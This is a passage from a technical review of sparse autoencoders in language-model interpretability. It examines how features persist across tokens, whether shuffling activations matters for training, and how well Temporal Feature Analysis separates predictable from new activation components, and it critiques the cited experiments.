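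Luo and colleagues computed the ratio at lags from 1 to 512 tokens, in documents cut to at most 1,024 tokens. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents so that no two adjacent sentences came from the same one. Each sentence in this shuffled text is still coherent, but the sentences have no common topic.

The median ratio across latents was high at a lag of 1 in both kinds of text. It was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural documents, but fell to about zero well before that in shuffled text. Luo and colleagues summarised the decay with a power law, $R(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, and found $\beta \approx 0.32$ for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled text. The table shows what these exponents imply, with the chain for comparison.

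| Share of the lag-1 value that remains | Lag 2 | Lag 16 | Lag 64 | Lag 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural documents, fitted curve | 80% | 41% | 26% | 14% |
| Shuffled sentences, fitted curve | 53–55% | 8–9% | 2–3% | under 0.5% |
| Two-state chain with 100-token runs | 99% | 86% | 53% | 0.6% |

The chain's curve stays near its starting value over short distances and then falls almost to zero, while the natural curve drops at once but has a long tail. Giving each latent its own chain with a different run length would not explain this shape, because the latents would keep the same order at every lag and the median would still decay exponentially. If the power law describes the data well, a typical latent must have more than one timescale. For instance, it might respond in short bursts during a passage whose subject lasts much longer.

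Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) note in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that power-law decay is typical of hierarchical structures, while decay is exponential in a chain where each state depends only on the previous one. Text made up of phrases, paragraphs and chapters fits the hierarchical description.

The long tail can occur without long runs of activity. A latent that is active on a random 20% of the tokens in its documents, and almost nowhere else, would have a ratio of about 0.2 at a lag of 512, although its runs would average only 1.25 tokens. At long lags, the ratio mainly reflects how different the latent's documents are from the average document. The ratio is useful evidence of a document-level signal, but it doesn't measure how long activity lasts without interruption.

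The choice of latents may also affect the median. Luo and colleagues kept only latents that were active at least 256 times, with at least 64 usable starting tokens at every lag. A later analysis of theirs applied the same thresholds to 128 documents, or at most about 131,000 tokens. With 16,384 latents and a budget of 20 active latents per token, an average latent would be active about 160 times in a sample of that size, which is below the minimum of 256. A latent for a rare subject could still pass by being active hundreds of times in a single long document, but its ratio would then describe only that document.

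### Whether past activity improves later reconstruction

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a latent's earlier activity helps to reconstruct a later activation. They began with the SAE's ordinary reconstruction $\hat x^{(t)}$ and added a contribution from the latents that were active $\tau$ tokens before:

$$\hat x_{\text{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat x^{(t)} + \sum_j w_{\tau,j}\, f_j^{(t-\tau)}\, v_j.$$

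Here $v_j$ is the vector that latent $j$ normally adds to a reconstruction, and $w_{\tau,j}$ is a single adjustable weight. If the weight is positive, past activity of the latent adds more of $v_j$ to the current reconstruction. Luo and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each lag on 200 documents and measured the improvement on 100 others.

| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag | Positive weights at lag 1 |
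|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 76% |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 91% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 80% |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 82% |

For the control, they refitted the weights using past activity from shuffled text, while still reconstructing activations from natural documents. The improvement was slightly below zero at every lag, which rules out the possibility that the extra weights help by correcting some general bias in the SAE. This control is weaker than the one for the persistence ratio because it breaks the connection between neighbouring words as well as between sentences. The original gain at lag 1 could therefore come largely from local grammar, so the gain at lag 32 is more relevant to document-level features.

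These gains are very small. The BatchTopK SAE already explains about 94% of the variance in Pythia's activations, so removing 0.89% of the remaining error recovers about 0.05% of the total variance. For Gemma, the figure is about 0.1%. Such small gains are compatible with strong persistence, because the test measures only what the SAE misses, and the current activation already contains most of what has persisted. If an SAE represented French perfectly at every token, adding the information that the previous token was French would not improve it. The gains suggest that SAEs lose a little of the lasting signal, which Luo and colleagues take as a reason to build dictionaries whose latents have a memory.

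### Position, early tokens and repeated words

An effect of position could look like persistence if the projection onto a direction rose steadily through every text. A latent on that direction would tend to be active late in a document, where the projection is above average anyway. The persistence ratio subtracts one average for all positions, so it would not remove this effect. But shuffled text should show the same effect if its sequences are about the same length as the natural ones. Since the signal in shuffled text falls to about zero, position can account for little of the long tail.

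Attention to early tokens is another possible cause. If many heads attend to the opening of a text, every later token receives similar information from it, so activations far apart will resemble each other. When the opening is a marker that begins every text, this contribution is much the same in all documents. Subtracting the average then removes most of it, but it still affects the uncentred cosines. Lubana and colleagues include a "First Token" baseline in their projection test, presumably to show how much that token alone explains.

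When heads attend to a title or first sentence, their contribution differs between documents, so subtracting an average does not remove it. But attention to the opening sentence would also keep the persistence ratio high in shuffled text. The near-zero values at long lags are therefore evidence against it as the main explanation. They are also evidence against simple copying, because a copied feature would persist into the next document unless the model stopped copying at the break.

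Neither of Luo and colleagues' controls rules out repeated words as an explanation. An article about enzymes repeats the word "enzyme" more often than a mixture of unrelated sentences does, so a token-level latent for that word would have a higher persistence ratio in natural text. But if the word makes up 3% of the article's tokens and the latent's direction is otherwise at its usual level, the ratio at long lags is only about 0.03. Exact repetition could explain part of the persistence at long lags, especially if related words such as "protein" also raise the projection, but it could not keep the ratio high at short lags.

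Cagnetta and Acevedo provide a way to assess repetition in whole activations. They subtract the average activation at each position and scale the result so that its average squared length is 1. The autocorrelation is then the average dot product between activations $\tau$ tokens apart:

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\right],$$

where $\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}$ is the adjusted activation at token $T$ in layer $\ell$. At layer 0, before any attention, an activation depends only on the token and its position. Subtracting the average removes the position. If different tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, what remains is proportional to how often the same token recurs beyond chance. Layer 0 therefore shows roughly how much correlation repeated words can produce without any processing of context.

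In Gemma 2 9B, a larger model of the same family, the correlation decays more slowly in deeper layers. The text is the same at every layer, so repeated words alone do not readily explain the difference. Deeper layers could still give more weight to words that tend to recur, such as names and technical terms.

A synthetic experiment supports the link between slow decay and lasting properties. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small transformer on 32-token sequences generated by a branching tree of hidden variables, in which higher variables governed longer blocks of tokens. The correlation dropped at the lags where these blocks ended, and the model's encodings of the relevant variables accounted for 55% to 95% of the correlation.

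The hidden variables are unknown in real text, so the experiment used SAE latents as a substitute. Layers and models with longer-lasting latents had larger correlations. Removing the persistent latents from the activations lowered the correlation significantly, while removing a non-persistent variable did not. Some drop was to be expected, since the removed latents were chosen for their persistence. The experiment also doesn't rule out repetition as an explanation, because a latent for a recurring word can count as persistent. Measuring the persistence ratio only at later tokens that repeat no word from the starting sentence would separate persistence from repetition more directly.

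## The view that token-by-token sparsity is enough

On this view, features can persist for hundreds of tokens without posing a problem for superposition theory or sparse autoencoders. Both can keep treating a corpus as a collection of separate tokens, because token order does not affect which dictionary is best.

Few researchers argue at length that token-by-token sparsity is enough. It is mostly a working assumption, built into loss functions and training code. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) published a typical training recipe for Anthropic's SAEs in *Circuits Updates*. They define the loss for one activation vector at a time and mention, without giving a reason, that the rows of the dataset are shuffled. But the assumption has a stronger justification than its users usually give.

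### The shuffling argument

Suppose that a model has processed a corpus and produced $N$ activation vectors, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The loss of a standard SAE is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big[\lVert x_t - \hat x_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, P\big(f_\theta(x_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the SAE's weights, $f_\theta(x_t)$ for the latents' coefficients, $P$ for the sparsity penalty and $\lambda$ for its strength. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but it chooses its latents by looking at $x_t$ alone, so its loss has the same form.

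Each term depends on a single vector, so shuffling the $N$ vectors reorders the terms without changing their sum. This is true for every $\theta$, so the $\theta$ with the lowest loss also stays the same. The toy model's loss has this property too, because Elhage and colleagues write it as an integral over $p(x)$, the distribution of a single input.

The argument requires the vectors to stay fixed, so the model reads intact documents and only the resulting vectors change places. Shuffling the words before the model reads them would change the activations, because a comma in scrambled text no longer comes with evidence that the text is French.

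Persistence alone therefore cannot change the optimal dictionary. Two corpora with the same distribution of single activation vectors have the same optimal dictionary, even if French activations come in long runs in one corpus and are scattered across the other.

Lasting properties of a text may well change $p(x)$, the distribution of feature activations at a single token. Suppose that every token in one corpus has 20 active features, while in a second corpus, half the tokens have 10 and half have 30. Both average 20, but the number of pairs that could interfere at a token is 190 in the first corpus and 240 on average in the second. A toy model with a fixed average and independent features would not capture this difference. Fixing that would take a more realistic $p(x)$, but not one that includes time.

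The shuffling argument is a proof about the SAE loss and the toy loss, and it takes the activations as given. But the language model that produced them learned from text in its proper order, and its loss would change if its input were scrambled. Persistence could therefore have influenced which directions the model uses before any SAE was trained on them, for instance if errors that add up over many tokens raise the loss more than isolated ones. The argument applies to real models only as far as the toy loss captures what their training rewards.

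### A budget that varies by token

A TopK SAE is a poor fit if the number of active features differs between tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) address this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by pooling the coefficients of all $n$ tokens in a batch and keeping the $n \times k$ largest.

This design, with an average of 32 latents per token, reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. It used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It used the fewest on the markers that open each text, where the model has nothing to represent yet.

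This answers part of the worry that lasting properties crowd out the details of the current word. A token deep in a document can use more latents without any rule about time. However, Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, so their result doesn't show whether a document's four-hundredth token would get more latents than its fortieth. The average number of latents per token is also still fixed, so there would be little to redistribute if most tokens in a corpus carried many lasting properties.

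BatchTopK is a partial exception to the shuffling argument, because the latents that a token keeps during training depend on the other tokens in its batch. If a batch contained only one dense legal document, all its tokens would need many latents and would have to compete with each other. The exception disappears if the whole dataset forms one batch, as Lubana and colleagues assume for simplicity, and it matters little if each batch is a random sample of the corpus. After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection across the batch with one fixed threshold, so the finished encoder treats each token separately.

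### Why researchers shuffle activations

In practice, researchers run a language model on many documents, store the activation vectors in a large buffer, shuffle them, and draw training batches from the result. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which trains a related kind of sparse network on an 8-billion-parameter model, uses at most 512 tokens from each sequence and a buffer of 163,840 tokens, so a full buffer draws on at least 320 sequences. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a buffer of a million tokens to avoid unstable training. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the purpose of shuffling is to reduce variance in the training signal.

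These reasons concern the route to the optimum, which the shuffling argument leaves open. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, using the average of the adjustments that its tokens call for. Tokens from one document call for similar adjustments, so they tell the SAE less than the same number of unrelated tokens would. If a batch of $n$ tokens consists of stretches of $m$ tokens from different documents, and the adjustments for two tokens in a stretch have an average correlation of $\rho$, the batch is worth about

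$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With $\rho = 0.1$, a batch of 4,096 tokens made up of 128-token stretches is worth about 300. Made up of 2,048-token stretches, it is worth about 20.

The few tests of shuffling fit this pattern. Conmy (2023), in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 128-token sequences and batches of 4,096. His three unshuffled SAEs were among the best in their trade-off between using few latents and preserving the model's predictions, though he had expected training to get much worse without shuffling. The experiment was informal and the training runs were short, and Conmy did not recommend giving up shuffling.

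By contrast, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that shuffling the buffer was important for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with sequences of 2,048 tokens. Likely reasons include the longer sequences and the deeper model, which can put more shared information about a document into each token.

Nobody seems to have measured how thoroughly activations need to be shuffled. For *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would bring little improvement, but did not check this systematically. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, included the question in a list of open projects. The question matters for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained using their effect on later layers. Shuffling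 is impossible there because those layers need the activations of a whole text in order.

Shuffling is needed because activity persists across tokens, so activations from the same document are not independent, which makes training less efficient. But shuffling also discards the order of the tokens. An SAE with memory has to be trained on intact sequences, as Luo and colleagues did with stretches of 256 tokens.

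### Latents that are active on many tokens

Sun and colleagues provide evidence against the general form of the objection that the standard loss misses anything active for a long time because it favors sparsity. They studied dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10% of all tokens. Ordinary SAEs learn a fair number of these despite the pressure to use few latents, and researchers had suspected that they were a by-product of training.

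To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

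So the dense latents reflect directions along which the activations really vary at a large share of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's coefficient cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some of these quantities are easy to name, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text.

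This supports the standard account, because the directions appeared in SAEs that have no rule about time. But most document-level features are much rarer. The French feature, at 0.9% of the corpus, is far below the 10% threshold, so an SAE that represents sentence position well could still represent French badly. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

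### What a model can read at one position

Another argument for the standard account is based on how a transformer works. The feed-forward block at token $t$ receives only the vector $x_t$. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a feature is a direction in this vector, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step. A neuron could not detect a feature spread over several positions in this way.

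Attention does combine positions, but it also works from single vectors. The output of an attention head at token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \leq t} a_{ts}\, W_V\, x_s,$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix and the weight $a_{ts}$ depends on how well $x_s$ matches $x_t$ compared with the vectors at other positions. Each $x_s$ goes through the same matrix, whatever its neighbours are. The model has no separate store for facts about a passage. If it is to use the fact that a text is French, that fact has to be recoverable from the vectors at individual tokens. A good description of each vector would then seem to describe everything the next layer can use.

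The reply is that "what the model can read" should include what attention adds from earlier tokens. Suppose the same vector $u$ occurs in two documents, at tokens with different earlier context. In the next layer, attention adds $c_1$ to $u$ in the first document and $c_2$ in the second, so the feed-forward neurons can respond differently to $u + c_1$ and $u + c_2$. The effect of $u$ then depends on the context, but an encoder that receives only $u$ has to give both tokens the same latents. If only single vectors mattered, a transformer would do little more than predict each word from the one before it.

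This reply does not hold after the last attention layer, where nothing can add more context. The vector at each token must by then contain everything the model will use to predict the next one. How often models leave vectors ambiguous in earlier layers is an empirical question.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found pairs of opposite dense latents that stay active over long stretches of text and seem to change their meaning between documents. For example, one pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

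Sun and colleagues then pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and let it continue the text. They used a second language model to classify which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the clearest effects, the result was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. The directions had a consistent effect within a document but no obvious one across documents.

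These latents may still have a fixed meaning that is too abstract for anyone to recognise, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. But if their meaning does depend on context, the standard account is right that an SAE working token by token can find such a direction, and wrong that looking at one token is enough to tell what it stands for.

### Whether the best dictionary is the most useful one

The shuffling argument shows that persistence doesn't change the optimum. That optimum could still be a poor description of the model, because a loss that doesn't depend on token order has the same minimum whether or not order matters.

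A simple calculation gives an idea of what the loss ignores. An efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to record an event of probability $p$. Suppose a code treats every token separately and uses only the French feature's overall activation rate, 0.9% of tokens. It takes about 6.8 bits to record each activation, and about 3,060 bits to record the on/off pattern in a 500-token French letter. A code that first records that the letter is French, and then assigns a 90% probability to activity on each token, takes about 240 bits to record the same pattern.

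The optimum may also lack a latent for French. Suppose a model represents a French noun as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for French and one for nouns. An SAE with a latent for each direction has an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with a single latent for French nouns, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the vector equally well with a penalty of about 1.41. With 50 languages and 10 word classes, a latent for every combination requires 500 latents instead of 60, but 500 is still a small part of a dictionary of 16,384.

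If the dictionary has room for enough latents, the standard loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary. On a French page, that SAE switches between latents for French nouns, French verbs and so on, and no latent stays active throughout. Because the loss is computed separately at each token, shuffling the tokens doesn't change which dictionary has the lower loss.

A standard SAE reconstructs activations less well than it could because it ignores earlier tokens. In a test by Luo and colleagues, past activations explained part of its remaining error. The stronger objection is that its latents are harder to understand than they need to be, which reconstruction error does not measure. Conmy calls interpretability and usefulness the most important measures of an SAE, but he left them out of his comparison because they are much harder to calculate. Bussmann and colleagues did not directly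 test whether people could interpret their latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs because the two designs are so similar.

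## The view that activations should be split into predictable and new parts

When a text is in English, a standard SAE has to record that fact at every token. Supporters of a split want the encoder to predict the lasting part of each activation from earlier tokens and use its sparse latents only for what has changed.

### The cost of repeating a fact

Suppose an SAE can use 20 latents per token, so a 500-token text has 10,000 places for active latents. If the text has 8 lasting properties, such as its language, genre and subject, and each has its own latent, these latents fill 4,000 places and leave 12 per token for everything else. An encoder that recorded each property only once, where it first became clear, would need 8 places for them. This would free 3,992 places, or almost 8 per token.

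This saving requires the decoder to use earlier codes too. The code at token 300 contains no latent for English, so the decoder has to find the last recorded language and add the English direction. If the text switches to Cantonese, the encoder records the change, and the decoder uses the Cantonese direction from then on.

A standard SAE can also represent one token as the middle of a long English passage and the next as the middle of a long Chinese passage. No real text contains that sequence, so a code that allows for it is longer than necessary. The earlier calculation for the French letter measured the same kind of inefficiency.

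The figure of 8 places assumes that each property's strength is constant. The French feature described earlier is inactive on 10% of tokens in French documents. If those gaps fall at random, the feature switches on or off about 90 times in 500 tokens. Recording only the changes would take about 90 places, while recording every activation would take 450. Eight such features would need about 720 places instead of 3,600. If their strength also varied from token to token, an exact record would need a correction at almost every token.

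Errors would also last longer. A standard SAE that misses the French latent at one token can still find it at the next, but a missed change would affect every later token until the encoder corrected it. An autoencoder with access to many positions might also learn complicated computations of its own, which could make its latents as hard to interpret as the attention layers they are meant to explain.

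### How a penalty becomes a prior

Lubana and colleagues give a formal version of the complaint about standard SAEs, using the Bayesian reading introduced earlier. For codes $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, Bayes' rule gives

$$-\log P(z_{1:T} \mid x_{1:T}) = -\log P(x_{1:T} \mid z_{1:T}) - \log P(z_{1:T}) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right corresponds to the reconstruction error and the second, the prior, to the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is a sum over tokens, $\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)$, then

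$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big).$$

The right-hand side has one factor per token, and every factor has the same form, so the codes are independent over time and all follow the same distribution. This is Proposition 4.1 in the paper.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so Lubana and colleagues rewrite its fixed limit as a penalty on $(\lVert z_t \rVert_0 - K)^2$, where $\lVert z_t \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. The resulting prior makes every set of $K$ latents equally likely at every token. With 20 active latents out of 16,384, the prior gives a latent for French a 0.12% chance of being active at the next token, whether or not it is active now. BatchTopK fits the proposition only approximately, for the same reason it is a partial exception to the shuffling argument.

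The choice of prior matters most when an activation is ambiguous. If an encoder uses the French feature's corpus frequency of 0.9% as its prior and ignores earlier tokens, the evidence at a token must favour the feature by a factor of more than 110 before it is more likely to be active than not. A second encoder that also uses the feature's activity at the previous token would start from a 90% probability if the feature was active there, and the evidence would have to favour the feature's absence by a factor of more than 9 to make it more likely inactive. At a comma or a personal name, where evidence of French may be weak, the first encoder could drop the feature and the second would keep it. Ignoring earlier tokens is therefore one possible cause of intermittent firing.

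When the evidence is strong, the prior makes little difference, and the encoder can still return the same latent at consecutive tokens. Proposition 4.1 identifies information that the objective does not use, but it doesn't show that the SAE will miss lasting features.

### A budget below the local dimension

Proposition 4.2 assumes that activations lie on a smooth surface and defines $m(x)$ as the number of independent directions in which one can move from activation $x$ while staying on that surface. On an ordinary sphere, for example, $m$ is 2 everywhere. According to the proposition, an SAE with low reconstruction error and a budget $K$ smaller than $m(x)$ uses more than one set of latents for activations near $x$. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

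The proof is by contradiction. If the SAE used the same $K$ latents throughout the neighbourhood, its decoder would combine only $K$ fixed directions, so its outputs would span at most $K$ dimensions. The activations span $m$ dimensions, so the SAE would lose some of their variation and its error would be high.

Lubana and colleagues give the example of a conversation that goes through the days of the week. The activations may form a connected shape in which neighbouring days are close together. An SAE with too small a budget would cut this shape into pieces and give each piece different latents, so its codes would not show how the days are related.

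The main text states the result for $K \leq m(x)$, but the proof works only for $K < m(x)$. When $K = m(x) = 2$, for example, two latents can span a flat, two-dimensional patch, and an SAE can use those same two latents for every point in it. The proposition also requires low error without specifying the size of the neighbourhood. Activations in a very small neighbourhood hardly differ, so a fixed set of latents can describe them all with little error. The SAE has to switch latents only when the neighbourhood is large enough for the directions those latents miss to matter.

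The result also does not show that latents for document-level features will switch on and off. If the French feature has a constant strength on a French page, it shifts every activation by the same amount and adds nothing to the local dimension. Even where the budget is too small, the proposition implies only that some latent must change. An SAE with a budget of 20 active latents could keep one latent for French active throughout and change the other 19. Also, the activations in a neighbourhood are similar, but they need not come from adjacent tokens or even from the same document.

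It is also unclear whether the condition $K < m(x)$ holds in a language model. Lubana and colleagues found that dimension rises with position, but the dimension they measured describes how activations spread across documents. In the earlier example of 200 equally common subjects, that measure gives 200, but the local dimension is zero if each subject is a single point, because one cannot move smoothly between isolated points.

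The conference version of the paper keeps Proposition 4.1 and omits Proposition 4.2. It still argues that an SAE can fail when activations contain more concepts than the SAE's budget allows. That argument doesn't depend on the geometry, since the cost example shows how lasting properties can crowd out others.

### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis. The conference version renames it Temporal SAE, although it differs from the Temporal Sparse Autoencoders of Bhalla and colleagues. It divides each activation into a predictable part and a new part, both built from the same dictionary $D$:

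$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

To compute the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, an encoder $\phi$, made of a linear map and a ReLU, first converts each activation. An attention layer $f$ then compares the current activation with the earlier ones and combines the earlier ones accordingly:

$$z_{p,t} = f\big(\{\phi(D^\top x_1), \dots, \phi(D^\top x_{t-1})\},\; \phi(D^\top x_t)\big).$$

In its simplest form, $f$ is a weighted average of the past, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The method subtracts the predictable part from the activation and passes what is left to a TopK or BatchTopK encoder $\sigma$:

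$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big).$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error of the two parts together, with a sparsity penalty on the new code alone:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}).$$

On a French page, nearly all earlier activations contain the French direction. Any weighted average of them also contains it at roughly its usual strength, so the sparse code doesn't have to include it. If the page switches to English, only French tokens come before the first English token, so its new code has to represent the difference between their weighted average and its actual activation. After a few more words, the attention layer can give most of its weight to the English tokens.

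"Predictable" is used loosely here, because the attention layer uses the current activation to compute its weights. If the current word is a noun, the layer can give earlier nouns more weight, and the predictable part will then include the noun feature. The split therefore doesn't match the distinction between document-level and token-level features. A short-lived feature can count as predictable if the text already contains similar tokens. For instance, Lubana and colleagues report that in "The old man the boat", the predictable codes link the words in a way that fits the correct reading, with "man" as the verb, even though that relation lasts for only a few words.

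The objective does not fully determine the split either. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations faster than an attention layer learns to predict them, so the new part dominates early in training. In successful runs, the predictable part later accounts for most of the reconstruction. In some runs on Llama 3.1 8B, however, the new part suddenly became dominant again, leaving the predictable part useless. Changing the sparse encoder from TopK to BatchTopK fixed this in the model's middle layers.

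At layer 26, about 81% of the way through Llama, the new part still came to dominate. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deeper layers discard context that no longer helps predict the next token. If so, the assumptions of standard SAEs may suit those layers. They also propose changing the objective so that the predictable part must by itself reconstruct the activation, and the new part must reconstruct only the remainder.

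### Reconstruction compared with standard SAEs

Lubana and colleagues trained their method and several standard SAEs on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, collected on text from the Pile. They also trained a version of their method with only the predictable part. In the table, normalised error is the squared reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations, so lower is better.

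| Measure and text | BatchTopK SAE | Predictable part only | Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error, stories | 0.152 | 0.34 | 0.139 |
| Normalised error, web text | 0.139 | 0.36 | 0.139 |
| Normalised error, code | 0.149 | 0.38 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained, stories | 72% | 29% | 73% |
| Variance explained, web text | 79% | 40% | 79% |
| Variance explained, code | 75% | 33% | 75% |

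The combined method has about 9% less error than the BatchTopK SAE on stories, the same error on web text and about 2% more on code. If lasting properties took up 40% of an SAE's places, as in the example, freeing those places should reduce the error by more than this at the same sparsity. The results suggest that either lasting properties use far fewer places in practice or the method doesn't use the freed places to improve reconstruction.

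The version with only the predictable part has more than twice the error of the full method on all three kinds of text. This result counters the possible objection that the attention layer is powerful enough to reconstruct anything by itself.

Lubana and colleagues also found that, within the trained method, the predictable part accounts for 74% to 81% of the length of the reconstruction. They describe this as consistent with their earlier finding that 500 past activations can express up to 80% of the variance. But length and variance are different quantities, and the predictable part explains only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explains 64% to 66%. Much of the predictable part's length must therefore come from something that changes little between tokens, such as the average activation, which carries no information about a particular text.

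They also report that the errors left by each part alone are nearly perpendicular, and conclude that the parts capture separate information. Their figures are hard to reconcile with perpendicular errors. On web text, the normalised error is 0.49 for the predictable part alone and 4.28 for the new part alone, a total of 4.77. If these errors are perpendicular and the parts together reproduce the activation with an error of 0.139, the total can be at most about 1.9. A constant offset that belongs to neither part could explain the mismatch. Without such an explanation, the perpendicular errors are weak evidence that the parts capture separate information.

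### Slow signals and event boundaries

The most direct evidence that the predictable code captures lasting information comes from short stories. Lubana and colleagues treated the activations in each story as a signal over time and used a Fourier transform to separate slow variation from fast variation. They set the boundary at one cycle every 20 tokens, a tenth of the highest measurable frequency. This left about half of the signal on each side.

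To compare a code with the slow part, they calculated how similar each pair of tokens was in the code and in the slow part. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
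| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The standard SAEs capture some of both parts but are closer to the fast one. The predictable and new codes divide the signal much more clearly. But part of this result follows from the design, because averaging over past tokens smooths out fast variation in any signal. A simple moving average of the activations would be a useful comparison. If it also scored around 0.75, the result would provide little evidence about what the attention layer had learned.

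The test is also weak evidence about properties of a whole document. The stories were at most about 100 tokens long, so a slow signal might last only a sentence or two. Standard CKA also subtracts what all the tokens have in common, so a feature for English that stayed equally strong throughout an English story would have almost no effect on the score.

Lubana and colleagues wanted a test with known event boundaries, so they asked GPT-5 to write 50 stories with sudden changes of event. In one, two girls look at the stars until one opens a laptop and types a Python program. Most stories were under 150 tokens. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that the labels matched their own impressions. They then measured the cosine similarity between the codes of pairs of tokens, some from the same event and some from different events.

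The predictable codes were much more similar within events than across them. The new codes and the standard SAEs' codes generally had low similarity in both cases, though the ReLU SAE's codes tended to be similar everywhere. The pattern was much the same on Llama 3.1 8B, although the SAEs for that model had not finished training.

The distance between tokens could account for some of the difference. In a 120-token story with four equally long events, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, and two from different events are about 50 apart. Smoothed codes would be more similar at 10 tokens than at 50 even if they contained no information about events. Comparing pairs at equal distances, with and without an event boundary between them, would avoid this problem. The researchers also subtracted the average code to remove information common to all tokens, so this test,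 too, excludes features that stay constant for a whole story.

Adding random noise to the activations produced coarser blocks of similar tokens in the predictable code, and the method's explained variance fell more slowly than that of the standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues interpret the coarser blocks as a sign that the code reflects events at several scales. But averaging also reduces noise, and if the noise is independent at each token, averaging 20 tokens equally cuts the noise variance to a twentieth.

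### What the predictable code contains

A dialogue test comes closer to a document-level feature, because a speaker's role can last for hundreds of tokens. Lubana and colleagues ran the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from the Ultrachat dataset through the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They plotted the codes in two dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep similar points close together. Only the predictable codes clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's. The test is visual, but the method that produced the codes had been trained on the original model rather than the chat version, so the separation did not depend on training with conversations.

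In another test, the researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and generated 500-token texts by moving at random between neighbouring words. The model can learn the grid only from the text. The predictable codes reproduced the grid's shape, while standard SAE codes did so only partly. Replacing the predictable code of the last word with that of another word changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Changing the code for the new part also had an effect for two of those four. Replacing standard SAE codes had essentially no such effect.

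This experiment is the strongest evidence that the model uses the information in the predictable code. The grid stays the same throughout a text, but the current position on it changes with every word. So the predictable code must carry some fast-changing information, presumably because the attention layer computes its weights from the current activation.

The original idea was to record each lasting property once, with a single latent. Temporal Feature Analysis removes such properties from the sparse code but spreads them over many entries in the predictable code, which has no limit on its number of active entries. In a dictionary of about 10,000 entries, roughly 2,000 contribute mainly to the predictable code and the other 8,000 mainly to the new one. It would still be hard to tell from the predictable code whether a text is French.

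Lubana and colleagues reply that the predictable code is simple in another sense. Within a text it has an effective rank of only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the new code, so it varies along few directions even though many entries are active. The low rank restricts the code but doesn't make those directions meaningful. The researchers labelled only latents from the new code, using the texts that activated them most strongly. The latents they found for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang seemed about as easy to interpret as those in Gemma Scope.

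The attention layer can also be large. A single unreduced matrix that maps 10,000 entries to 10,000 others has 100 million weights, while the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has about 23 million. Lubana and colleagues found that narrower attention matrices gave similar reconstruction, so the method may not need this size, but they did not pursue the idea further. Even a narrow attention layer adds a component that someone has to interpret, which is the risk of letting an encoder look across positions.

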